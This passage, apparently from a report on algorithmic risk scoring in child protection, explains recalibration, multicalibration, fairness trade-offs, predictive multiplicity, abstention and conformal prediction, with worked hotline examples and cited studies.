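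Recalibration helped greatly when the event rate had changed. In data from a stroke trial, 80% of patients in one population died or became dependent, compared with 55% in another. Logistic recalibration on 500 local patients cut the estimated calibration error from at least 0.20 to at most 0.023. Ebrahim recommends at least 500 local patients, and the hotline's 5,000 referrals are well above that.

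Logistic recalibration can fit poorly even with a large sample. In *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), Platt scaling raised one measure of miscalibration from 0.035 to 0.383 for a model of laptop ownership built on US census survey data, while isotonic regression lowered it to 0.013. The analysts therefore need to check whether the corrected scores are better, using the half of the referrals they set aside.

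### Multicalibration

A single correction for everyone can't fix errors that differ between groups. If the groups are few, large and separate, analysts can fit a correction for each, as *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) does by diagnosis. But a child belongs to many overlapping groups, such as those defined by age, district or type of allegation. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated simultaneously within every group on a chosen list.

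Their algorithm searches for a group and score band where the average score doesn't match the actual removal rate, corrects the scores there, and repeats. Suppose the hotline's list includes "all referrals" and "families who moved to the county in the past year". Of the 700 referrals with a corrected score of 0.35, 245 ended in removal, exactly the predicted number. But 200 of the 700 involve families who moved recently, and only 40 of those ended in removal, a rate of 0.20, so the algorithm lowers these 200 scores by 0.15. The other 500 referrals still score 0.35, but 205 of them ended in removal, a rate of 0.41, so the next pass raises their scores by 0.06.

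After each correction the algorithm goes through the list again, because the changed scores now fall in different bands. It stops when no sufficiently large combination is off by more than a chosen tolerance. It must eventually stop because each correction reduces the squared error between the scores and the true probabilities by at least a minimum amount, and the total error is finite. Checking the same cases repeatedly could lead the algorithm to correct chance patterns. To limit this, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give it a group's event rate only when the current score is clearly off, and they add random noise to that rate.

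Unlike logistic recalibration, this procedure can change the ranking. The 200 recently moved families used to rank above the new referral, but they now rank below it, with a score of 0.20 compared with its 0.23.

The guarantee has a tolerance, α. In every group on the list, after excluding at most a fraction α of its members, people with the same score have an average true probability within α of that score. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also proved that meeting the guarantee barely reduces overall accuracy. The guarantee does not cover groups that are missing from the list or too small, and it does not correct for bias in the recorded outcome.

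Multicalibration can need more data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proved that the number of cases must grow roughly as 1/ε³, where ε is the largest calibration error allowed in any group, if the list of groups can grow as ε shrinks. Halving the error then takes about eight times as many cases, compared with four times for ordinary calibration or for a small, fixed list of groups. The method that reached this rate gives randomised scores, so the same family could get two different scores from the same record. Under a mild assumption, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) reaches the same rate with fixed scores, which would be much easier for an agency to defend.

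The evidence is mixed on whether the extra work of multicalibration is worthwhile. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times, with 10 to 20 groups per dataset. On tabular data, which is what most agencies have, multicalibration did not improve the worst group's calibration for simple neural networks. Platt scaling or isotonic regression, which have no settings to tune, sometimes did nearly as well.

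*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports better results at Meta. The method needs only a list of characteristics. It uses decision trees to find the groups where scores are off, and stops when further corrections no longer help on held-out data. It significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. But Meta's systems make over a million such predictions per second, while the hotline has 10,000 referrals in total. It would do better to start with logistic recalibration, check a short list of large groups, and correct further only where a gap is clear.

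### Why the groups can't shrink to one person

Dividing children into ever smaller subgroups will not give every child an individually correct score. That standard is even stricter than strong calibration, which is already unattainable, and nobody could check whether the scores met it, because each child has only one outcome.

Among the 700 referrals with a corrected score of 0.35, every child may have had a 35% chance of removal, or removal may have been certain for 245 of them and impossible for the other 455, with the model unable to tell which were which. Both possibilities fit the records equally well. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) makes the general point that even if every person has a true probability, we can't tell from outcomes alone whether those probabilities are all 0 or 1 or somewhere in between. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proved that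 no test on a finite dataset can verify that a model with fixed scores is calibrated for each individual.

Analysts can still test two models against each other. If one model gives 0.20 and another gives 0.35 to the same large set of children, they can't both be right, and the removal rate in that set will show which is further off. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* uses such disagreements to correct the models. The more accurate model for that set may still be wrong about particular children, but this method lets agencies find and fix some errors without knowing any child's true risk.

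For the same reason, a vendor's assurance that a score "means the same thing" for everyone deserves caution. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that calibration within groups can't support this claim about individuals, because of the reference class problem. A score of 0.35 may match the outcome rate for a child's age group but not the rate for families who, like the child's, moved recently.

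### Calibration and equal error rates

A score that is calibrated in every group can still produce very different error rates between groups. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 referrals, every referral is scored either 0.10 or 0.40, and both scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups. The threshold is 0.25, as before.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals scored 0.10 | 500 | 800 |
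| Referrals scored 0.40 | 500 | 200 |
| Removals | 250 | 160 |
| Children not removed, but above the threshold | 300 of 750 (40%) | 120 of 840 (14%) |
| Children removed, but below the threshold | 50 of 250 (20%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |

Group A has many more needless investigations, and group B has many more missed removals. A different model could change these figures, but it could not make the groups equal on every measure. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that three conditions can all hold only if the groups have the same event rate or the model predicts perfectly. The conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that people who have the event get the same average score in both groups, and that people who don't have the event also get the same average score in both groups.

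The reason takes only a line of algebra. Let x be the average score of people who have the event and y the average score of everyone else, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. If a group's event rate is p, calibration makes its average score equal to p as well:

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

For given values of x and y, only one value of p satisfies this, unless prediction is perfect (x is 1 and y is 0). Two groups with different event rates therefore can't both satisfy it for the same x and y.

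The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as higher-risk more often than white defendants, and others replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) reports that 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the COMPAS data reoffended. At these rates, if the same share of flagged defendants reoffended in each group and the tool missed the same share of reoffenders, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

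Equal error rates and equal predictive value are easier to combine when event rates differ only slightly between groups. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) found that many models come close to achieving both, even when event rates differ moderately, if agencies accept small gaps between groups. But *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that equal error rates conflict even with a weaker form of calibration.

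Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend calibration with the example of a weather forecast. A forecaster gives a 80% chance of rain for each of ten days in one city and a 20% chance in another. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts were as good as anyone could ask, yet the sunny days in the first city had been given an 80% chance of rain, compared with 20% in the second. Unequal error rates therefore do not prove that the scoring is unfair. The analogy is weaker for child protection, because a higher removal rate in one group may reflect closer surveillance by the agency, and a calibrated score would reproduce that higher rate.

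If a screener will read the score as a probability, the score should be calibrated in each group. Distorting it to equalise error rates would make 0.30 represent a different risk depending on the family's group, and the screener would not know. The agency still has to decide whether it can accept the unequal error rates, and it can address them by changing the threshold or the action that follows.

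### Ranks or probabilities

Many agencies show workers a rank. On a scale from 1 to 20, the hotline's new referral would rank somewhere from 16 to 18, because 75% of referrals have lower scores and 10% have higher ones. Logistic recalibration doesn't change this rank, so a screener who saw only the rank couldn't tell that the correction had changed the recommendation from investigating to not investigating.

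Ranks can also combine risks that should be kept separate. Vaithianathan and colleagues explain that the first Allegheny tool used two models, one predicting removal and the other predicting a new report about a child whose referral the county had dismissed. Screeners saw only the highest rank from either model. A 15 could therefore mean a fairly high risk of removal or just frequent calls about a family, for instance because of a custody dispute. The county dropped the second model in 2018.

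Equal steps in rank can correspond to very unequal steps in risk. *Forks Over Knives* (2020) points out that neighbouring ranks could in principle have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99. Labels such as "high risk" also mislead when the event is rare. For example, the overall rate at which defendants miss a court date can be as low as 4.9%. But the paper also warns that finer-grained numbers may make judges' decisions less consistent, and that judges already disagree about which probability a legal standard implies.

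A rank is enough to choose the most urgent cases for a fixed number of places. Allegheny County does this for housing, with one tool that uses administrative records and another that uses a questionnaire. According to *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024), the developers calibrated the second tool so that a score of 10 means a similar risk on both. When staff use both tools, the higher score counts, which partly undoes the calibration because the higher of two imperfect estimates tends to be too high.

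Workers can also make good use of a rank. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial in which child-protection teams could consult a score from 1 to 20, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The trial did not compare the rank with a probability, so it doesn't show which works better. A threshold based on benefits and harms requires a probability, so an agency that prefers ranks can show the observed event rate next to each one, as Douglas County does.

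### When a language model supplies the number

An agency could also give a case to a language model and ask for a probability. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested this with two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Their scores often ranked people well but were poorly calibrated. On many datasets, the scores were too high or too low across the whole range. An intercept shift may correct much of that error if the agency has enough past cases with known outcomes.

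Larger models have done better on a different task. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated how often AI agents would succeed on cybersecurity tests, given the results of other agents. Their calibration errors were 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. But they were estimating success rates over many tasks, and a model that estimates such averages well may still be miscalibrated for individual families.

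Language models may also describe scores they did not produce. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for calibration when describing how likely an event was, while most other models did poorly. No model scored above 0.40 when describing how uncertain an estimate was. A summary could therefore state the hotline's 23% correctly but mislead the screener about how uncertain that figure is.

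## Measuring how much one person's score could have differed

The hotline's corrected score of 0.23 comes from one model. Another model that was just as accurate overall might have scored this family above the threshold of 0.25. Researchers call this disagreement between models predictive multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses to a crime contradict one another.

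### A hundred versions of the same model

To measure the instability, the analysts repeat the whole process that produced the score, including variable selection and recalibration, changing something each time that could reasonably have been different. They can draw a new training sample from the original records with replacement, so that some past cases appear more than once and others not at all. They can change the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of cases when fitting certain kinds of model. They can also make another defensible modelling choice, such as using decision trees instead of regression. They then discard any version that does clearly worse on held-out cases and score the same person with the rest.

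Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, propose two summaries of the results. The prediction interval width is the size of the range that contains the central 95% of a person's scores:

width = Q₀.₉₇₅ − Q₀.₀₂₅

where Q₀.₉₇₅ is the value with 97.5% of the scores below it, and Q₀.₀₂₅ the value with 2.5% below it. The decision flip rate is the share of all pairs of models that give the person opposite recommendations. If k of B models put the person at or above the threshold, this is:

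flip rate = k(B − k) / [B(B − 1) / 2]

Suppose the hotline trains 100 versions. The new referral's central range runs from 0.12 to 0.38, a width of 0.26, with 62 versions scoring it below the threshold and 38 above. Then 62 × 38 = 2,356 of the 4,950 pairs of versions disagree, which gives a flip rate of 0.48. The highest possible value is just over 0.5, so whether two versions agree on this recommendation is close to a coin toss. Barreñada and colleagues use a different measure, decision uncertainty, which is the share of models in the minority and would be 0.38 here.

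Analysts can keep the 100 versions and run each new call through all of them without retraining. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) tested how many versions are needed and what should vary between them, using artificial data in which half the cases were coin tosses. When they trained 10,000 decision trees on the same records and varied only the settings, they found far too little disagreement, but 200 trees trained on resampled records came close to the right answer.

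Another test used simple decision trees, for which a computer can list every good model. On the COMPAS data, 500 retrained trees gave conflicting predictions for 48% of people, compared with 52% for the full list of more than two million trees. A few hundred versions may therefore be enough if the training data also varies between them.

### 59,400 models for 100 patients

Barreñada and colleagues did this on a very large scale. Their models estimated the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant from six predictors, including age, tumour size and the blood marker CA125. They set aside 100 patients from the university hospital in Leuven, Belgium, and scored them with every model.

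The researchers combined 33 modelling approaches, 6 ways of defining measurements and filling in missing values, and 3 hospitals as the source of training data, which made 594 scenarios. For each scenario, they trained a model on each of 100 random samples, for 59,400 models in total. To see whether more data would help, they generated artificial patients resembling the real ones and repeated the process with larger training samples. The table shows the average width of a patient's 95% range.

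| What varied | 400 training patients | 10,000 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Training sample only | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Modelling approach only | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Measurements and missing values only | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Training hospital only | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Everything | 0.46 | 0.39 |

(The first, third and fourth rows are for logistic regression.)

More data nearly eliminated the variation from sampling but barely reduced the rest. At a treatment threshold of 10%, an average of 1% of models disagreed with the majority about whether to treat a patient when only the sample of 10,000 varied, compared with 11% when everything varied. The least stable patient's scores covered almost the entire scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary confidence interval reflects only the variation from sampling, so it can be narrow even when another competent team would have given the patient a different score.

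The mean AUC hardly changed, staying at 0.92 or 0.93 throughout. But individual AUCs among the 59,400 models ranged from 0.83 to 0.98 at 10,000 training patients, compared with 0.92 to 0.93 when only the sample varied. One method of filling in missing CA125 values used the median for patients with the same outcome, which a doctor could not do for a new patient, whose outcome is unknown. The hospitals also had very different malignancy rates, from 23% in Malmö to 50% in Rome, so recalibrating on Leuven patients would probably have removed some of the differences.

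The average range of 0.39 therefore probably overstates how much equally good models disagree. But Barreñada and colleagues think their study understates the full uncertainty, partly because every model used the same six predictors. The main finding also holds among logistic regressions alone, which had AUCs between 0.89 and 0.93. For these models, modelling choices produced an average range of 0.11 at 10,000 patients, nearly three times the range from sampling.

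### Logistic regression and neural networks

Miller and Blume asked whether flexible models are less stable than simple ones. They used data from GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart-attack treatments, to predict death within 30 days with a 9-parameter logistic regression and a 34,381-parameter neural network. They trained each model 100 times on 500 patients and 100 times on 5,000, and each time scored the same 10,000 other patients.

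The two models had similar overall error and were both about 92% to 93% accurate. Accuracy is a weak test here because only 7% of patients died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would be right 93% of the time. The neural network's scores for individual patients varied markedly more than the other model's in every comparison. Much of this variation was among high-risk patients, far above the treatment threshold of about 7%. A patient whose score moves between 30% and 50% gets the same recommendation each time, but a doctor who quotes the score to the family could give them very different expectations.

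The researchers report exact widths for simulated patients whose true risks they knew. These are the averages for patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, close to the threshold in that simulation:

| Model and what varied | 500 training cases | 5,000 training cases |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, new samples | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Neural network, new samples | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Logistic regression, new seeds only | 0 | 0 |
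| Neural network, new seeds only | 0.14 | 0.09 |

In these figures, the seed has a smaller effect than a new sample, though Miller and Blume describe the two as comparable. The seed's effect is a little over a quarter as large with 500 cases and about 60% as large with 5,000. Even so, it would be hard to explain to a patient why a random starting value moved their risk score by nine percentage points.

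The widths for logistic regression are zero because the standard fitting routine always reaches the same answer from the same data. When the researchers instead used stochastic gradient descent, the usual routine for neural networks, changing the seed alone produced widths of 0.08 and 0.11. An agency that uses logistic regression can avoid this variation simply by choosing the standard routine. If a neural network performs no better than logistic regression, its instability is a good reason not to use it.

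### How many people are affected

The hotline's referral is close to the threshold, where models are most likely to disagree. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured this disagreement across a whole prison population. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending, and built 78 alternative models with similar accuracy. Two models picked at random agreed on 91% of the people released in 2019. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of them, even though the models weighted the predictors quite differently. Most of the disagreement was about people near the threshold.

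Other studies have found more conflict. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), up to about half of cases received conflicting predictions from similarly accurate models, compared with roughly 30% in Catalonia. Singh and Castillo suggest that the restrictions they imposed, such as never letting a worse value on a risk factor lower a score, may have reduced disagreement. But they also trained all 78 models on the same records, a shortcut that greatly understated disagreement in tests by Frohnapfel and colleagues. The 91% may therefore be too optimistic.

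An average flip rate can also hide differences between groups. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites evidence that variation between models disproportionately affects people from minority groups. An agency that checks calibration by group should also compare flip rates by group.

### Does the range matter for the decision?

A screener who must choose immediately between investigating and closing a referral may not need the range. The expected gain from investigating rises linearly with the probability of removal, so only the average probability matters. Suppose the 100 scores average 0.23. With a benefit of 3 and a harm of 1, as before, the expected gain is 0.23 × 3 − 0.77 × 1 = −0.08, whether the scores run from 0.12 to 0.38 or from 0.22 to 0.24. The screener should close the referral either way.

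Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model's benefit to patients as a whole is enough to justify using it, even if an equally useful model would treat some of them differently. But they want doctors to consider this uncertainty when discussing options with a patient.

The arithmetic is correct for a forced choice between two actions. It is also a reason for the agency to use the average of its 100 versions, after checking that average's calibration, instead of whichever version it trained first. But screeners often have more than two options, and then the range can matter.

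One option is to look up missing information first. Suppose the versions give different scores because the parent's jail record failed to link and they handle the gap differently. For simplicity, let 62 of them give 0.15 and 38 give 0.36, which still averages 0.23. A clerk can find the record, and we assume a 62% chance that it supports the lower score and a 38% chance that it supports the higher one. If it supports 0.15, the screener closes the case as before. If it supports 0.36, investigating has an expected gain of 0.36 × 3 − 0.64 × 1, or 0.44. The search is therefore worth 0.38 × 0.44, or about 0.17, a sixth of the harm of a needless investigation. If the possible scores had been 0.22 and 0.24, the search would have been worth nothing, because the screener would have closed the case either way.

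The screener may also know something that the model doesn't, and the range matters for only some kinds of knowledge. Suppose the caller mentions a detail that is twice as common among children who are later removed as among those who are not. If the detail is unrelated to the model's errors, it doubles the odds of removal and raises the estimated risk from 0.23 to 0.37, however wide the range is.

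The situation is different if a supervisor has a separate estimate of the same risk, say 0.35, based on long experience with similar families. If that estimate is about as uncertain as the hotline's unstable score, and their errors are independent, the two should get equal weight, and the combined estimate is 0.29, above the threshold. If the 100 scores had run only from 0.21 to 0.25, and that range captured all the error in the score, the score should get about 42 times as much weight as the supervisor's estimate, and the combined estimate would stay at 0.23.

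Finally, the screener can pass the case on. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* gives the hypothetical example of Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom two good models still disagree. Because there are few people like him, an agency can give his case more time, refer it to a panel of experts, or use the prediction most favourable to him.

Singh and Castillo tested that last idea by giving each prisoner the lowest of the 78 scores. Compared with single models of the same type, the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as reoffenders fell from 43% to 28%, but the share of reoffenders missed rose from 17% to 31%. They defend the rule for punishment, where the law traditionally gives the defendant the benefit of the doubt. It would be much harder to defend at a child-protection hotline, where a second opinion makes more sense because using the score most favourable to the parents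 may leave the child in danger.

To decide which cases should get one, the agency needs both the width and the flip rate. A referral with scores from 0.24 to 0.26 can flip as often as one with scores from 0.12 to 0.38. But the agency would lose an expected gain of only 0.04 by closing the first case if the right score is 0.26, compared with 0.52 by closing the second if the right score is 0.38.

### Making the models agree

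Disagreement can also help analysts improve the models. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, start from an identity about the average of two models. If D is the average squared difference between their scores, then:

Brier(average) = [Brier(first) + Brier(second)] / 2 − D / 4

Suppose two hotline models both have a Brier score of 0.106 and their risk scores typically differ by 0.10, so the mean squared difference, D, is 0.01. Averaging the two models' risk scores lowers the Brier score to 0.1035. When two equally accurate models disagree, their average is more accurate than either, so neither is the best available.

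*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* gives a procedure for correcting the models themselves. Analysts collect the cases where model A's score is higher than model B's by more than a chosen tolerance, and separately those where it is lower by more than that. Suppose the first set contains 600 of the 10,000 past referrals, and 20% of those children were removed. A's scores for the set average 0.32 and B's average 0.18. A is off by 0.12 on average and B by 0.02, so the analysts subtract 0.12 from A's scores for this set. This lowers A's Brier score by the set's share of cases times the square of A's average error, 0.06 × 0.12², or about 0.0009. The analysts then compare the models again and repeat until few cases differ by more than the tolerance. As with multicalibration, the process must eventually end.

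This is compatible with the finding that many equally good models exist, because those models are usually all of one kind, such as linear scoring systems or small decision trees. A corrected model doesn't have to stay within that kind, so it can be more accurate than any of them.

In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues ran the procedure 4,517 times on well-known datasets about crime, credit, income and other outcomes. It always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limit was never lower than 344, and it nearly always eliminated the disagreement. But the researchers counted two scores as disagreeing only if the scores differed by more than 0.2. Hotline scores of 0.16 and 0.34 would therefore count as agreeing, even though they lead to opposite recommendations. A hotline would need a much smaller tolerance, which requires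 more data.

With more than two models, the result also depends on the order in which analysts reconcile them. In one dataset, two orders gave final squared errors of 0.155 and 0.146, so analysts must still make an arbitrary choice about the order. Simple averaging had a lower error than reconciliation on the one dataset where the researchers tried it. Reconciliation did better when some of the models were very poor, because a few bad models can make an average much less accurate.

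Agreement can also come from the way developers build a model. Eaton and colleagues studied stacking, which trains several models and combines their scores with a regression. They proved that the average squared difference between the scores from two independently built stacks of k models is at most four times the reduction in average squared error from doubling k. If going from 50 models to 100 would lower that error by only 0.0005, the scores from two teams' stacks of 50 would differ by at most about 0.045 in a typical case. An agency can estimate the reduction on held-out cases. But the proof doesn't require accurate models, so two teams with uninformative data could agree closely on poor scores.

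### What retraining cannot reveal

A stable score can still be wrong. A model that gives every referral the average removal rate of 0.135 will have a width close to 0 and a flip rate of 0, since small changes in the average won't bring it near the threshold. Miller and Blume acknowledge that simpler models vary less but may miss real patterns in the data. They also warn that their measures come with no formal guarantee. The range from 0.12 to 0.38 contains 95% of the retrained scores for this referral, but that doesn't mean the child's risk has a 95% chance of being in that range.

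Retrained models also share any faults in the records. If every version treats a missing jail record as zero, their scores can agree and still all be too low. Frohnapfel and colleagues point out that even complete agreement may only mean that the analysts tried too few alternatives.

An agency that buys its scores from a vendor may be unable to measure instability, because retraining requires the developer's code and training records. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that developers supply a tool that measures the disagreement for each new person, since often only the agency knows whom it will score. They argue that this could help developers comply with the European Union's AI Act, which requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report, when appropriate, how well the systems perform for "specific persons".

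## Withholding a score or marking a case as indeterminate

An agency that knows a score is unreliable can withhold it or mark the case as indeterminate, which researchers call abstention. Workers must then decide these cases, which are often the hardest, with less help than before.

### Three reasons to withhold a score

The simplest reason to withhold a score is missing information, which is why about 10% of Allegheny referrals had no score in April 2017. A blank field matters only if filling it could change the recommendation, so a fixed rule, such as withholding any score with more than five blank fields, would be crude. Analysts can instead enter each plausible value in turn and see whether the recommendation changes. The new referral in the previous section would score either 0.15 or 0.36, depending on a parent's missing jail record. The threshold of 0.25 lies between those scores, so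 it makes sense to withhold the score until a clerk has looked for the record. If the two possible scores had been 0.15 and 0.20, the hotline could show the score with the field still blank.

A case can also be unlike the training data, or "out-of-distribution". Analysts can check for this by measuring how far the new referral, and each of the 10,000 past referrals, is from the most similar training records. Suppose only 40 of the past referrals are at least as far away as the new one. If the new referral came from the same population, the chance of it ranking among the 41 most distant would be 41 / 10,001, or about 0.4%. An agency that withholds the risk score whenever this chance is below 1% will withhold it for about 1% of ordinary referrals by mistake, as well as for the unusual referrals the test catches.

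The test covers only what the records contain. A family can look ordinary in every recorded field while the caller describes something no screener has heard before. The test also can't detect a change in how the records relate to outcomes. If a court starts removing children less readily, new referrals may look just like old ones but have a lower risk of removal.

The remaining reason is too much uncertainty near the threshold. The new referral, with its corrected score of 0.23 and flip rate of 0.48, is a clear candidate. But whether to hand such a case to a person depends on the source of the uncertainty. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's error into four parts and matches each to a remedy. The remedy for systematic bias is to correct the model, and the remedy for epistemic uncertainty is to learn from more cases of the same kind. For the gap between the trained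 model and the best possible one, it is to calibrate the rule that decides which cases people review. Only ambiguity that no model could remove is a reason to pass the case to a person.

That last match relies on their assumption that the human reviewer always gives the correct answer. The assumption is reasonable when the question is whether a person would approve of a robot's action, but a hotline screener can't know whether a court will remove a child within two years. Handing an ambiguous case to the screener helps only if the screener can find information the model doesn't have.

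### How many cases to withhold

Analysts usually set the cut-off by plotting the error among the cases still scored against their share of all cases. For the hotline, the error should count a missed removal as three needless investigations, as before. At risk p, the recommended action then has an expected harm of 3p or 1 − p, whichever is lower. This harm is greatest at the threshold, where the recommendation is least dependable, and the analysts withhold the scores with the highest expected harm first. This table uses the corrected scores and counts harm in needless investigations.

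| Scores withheld | Share still scored | Needless investigations | Missed removals | Harm per 100 scored referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 605 | 955 | 34.7 |
| 0.23 | 85% | 605 | 625 | 29.2 |
| 0.23 and 0.35 | 78% | 150 | 625 | 26.0 |
| 0.23, 0.35 and 0.50 | 75% | 0 | 625 | 25.0 |
| All except 0.06 | 50% | 0 | 300 | 18.0 |

Withholding more scores always looks better on this measure, because the difficult cases drop out of the calculation. The agency also has to count what happens to those cases. If it follows the score for the 1,500 referrals at 0.23, it closes them all and misses 330 removals, for a harm of 990. If it instead withholds those scores, and the screeners have no other information and investigate half of the families at random, they miss 165 removals and carry out 585 needless investigations. The harm is then 1,080, which is 90 more than if the agency had followed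 the score.

Suppose the screeners can partly tell the cases apart, and investigate 40% of the children heading for removal and 20% of the others. The harm falls to 198 × 3 + 234, or 828, which is 162 less than the harm from following the score. If each withheld referral takes an extra half-hour, withholding adds 750 hours of staff time. To decide whether this is worthwhile, the agency needs to know how well its own screeners do on these cases and whether they have the hours, neither of which it can learn from the model's error curve.

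The extra work usually falls on the frontline worker, or on a supervisor if the agency requires a second opinion. Families may also have to wait longer. Zhang, Luo and colleagues had their system learn from each human review, which cut the number of reviews by 25% to 81% compared with other methods on four datasets from language, vision, driving and robotics. A hotline would struggle to do the same because it has to wait two years to find out whether a screener's decision was right.

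### Which families lose their scores

Withholding scores can affect some groups much more than others. A rule based on missing data mostly affects people with few records, such as families who have just arrived in the county. If the agency investigates indeterminate referrals by default, these families face more investigations than others with the same risk. If it closes those referrals by default, the families' children get less protection.

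Withholding uncertain scores can also make the remaining scores less fair. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Jones and others that passing only uncertain cases to people can widen the gaps in error between groups. This happens when a model is confidently wrong about a group. Suppose some families have part of their history filed under a second identity number, so the model scores them at 0.06 although 20% of such referrals end in removal. Their scores are far from the threshold, so the hotline never withholds them. Withholding the three highest scores lowers the average harm from 34.7 to 25.0 per 100 scored referrals, but for these families it stays at 60. An agency should therefore compare groups on both the share of scores withheld and the error among the scores it still shows.

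### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a more formal way to decide when a model's prediction is too uncertain. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it in the 1990s. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that the method keeps the existing model and turns its output into a set of possible outcomes. The set contains the true outcome at a chosen average rate, called coverage. The hotline has two possible outcomes, so a set can contain "removal", "no removal" or both, and a set with both amounts to an abstention.

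The most common version, split conformal prediction, starts with past cases that played no part in training the model. For each one, analysts calculate how badly the model's prediction fitted what happened:

s = 1 − (probability the model gave to the actual outcome)

They choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 0.10, and sort the n values of s from smallest to largest. The cut-off q is the value in position k, where

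k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For a new case, the set contains every outcome whose probability is at least 1 − q.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof based on ranks. It assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. The new case's s is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the combined list. The chance that it is among the k smallest is at least k / (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. When it is, s is no larger than q, so the true outcome is in the set. The model doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated for this guarantee to hold, though a poor model will produce many sets that contain both outcomes.

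The hotline's 10,000 referrals give these values of s, using the corrected scores:

| Corrected score | s if not removed | Referrals | s if removed | Referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 4,700 | 0.94 | 300 |
| 0.13 | 0.13 | 2,175 | 0.87 | 325 |
| 0.23 | 0.23 | 1,170 | 0.77 | 330 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 455 | 0.65 | 245 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 150 | 0.50 | 150 |

(Strictly, the analysts should use only the 5,000 referrals they kept out of the recalibration. If the removal rates are the same there, so is the cut-off.)

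For 90% coverage, k is 10,001 × 0.9, rounded up to 9,001. The value of s is 0.50 or less for 8,800 referrals and 0.65 for the next 245, so the cut-off is 0.65. An outcome is therefore included in the set if its probability is at least 0.35. "No removal" always qualifies, while "removal" qualifies only for the two highest scores. As a result, 9,000 sets contain only "no removal" and 1,000 contain both outcomes.

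These sets contain the actual outcome for 9,045 referrals, just over the guaranteed 90%. But they include "removal" for only 395 of the 1,350 children who were later removed, or 29%. No set contains "removal" alone. The method can reach 90% coverage while missing most removals because removals are uncommon. Predicting "no removal" for every family would be right 86.5% of the time. If an outcome occurred for only 1% of people, sets that never included it would reach 99% coverage.

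### Requiring coverage for each outcome

Analysts can instead require 90% coverage within each outcome by calculating one cut-off from the children who were removed and another from those who were not. For the hotline, the cut-offs are 0.94 for "removal" and 0.23 for "no removal". Every set now includes "removal", but only the sets for the three lowest scores also include "no removal". These make up 9,000 of the 10,000 sets, and they give the screener almost no information because they contain both outcomes.

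The other 1,000 sets contain "removal" alone, and 605 of them are wrong because the child was not removed. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because those 605 are only 7% of the 8,650 children who were not removed. But a screener who saw "removal" next to a guarantee of 90% coverage could easily take it to mean a 90% chance of removal, when only 39.5% of the children with that set were removed.

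Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, describe the same dilemma in identifying plants from photographs. Standard sets tend to omit rare species, while sets with a guarantee for each species become extremely long. One of their remedies is to use a cut-off between those of the two methods. With a cut-off halfway between them, the hotline would have 7,500 sets with only "no removal", 2,200 with both outcomes and 300 with only "removal", and would cover 54% of removals. The theoretical guarantee for overall coverage would drop from 90% to 80%.

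That compromise is useful to a botanist choosing from a thousand species, who can look through a shortlist, but two outcomes are too few to shortlist. When an event is rare, an agency should ask for coverage among the people who experience it, and should expect to find that the model can't separate them well from everyone else. The screener already learns more from the corrected score of 0.23 than from any of these sets.

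### COMPOSER and unfamiliar patients

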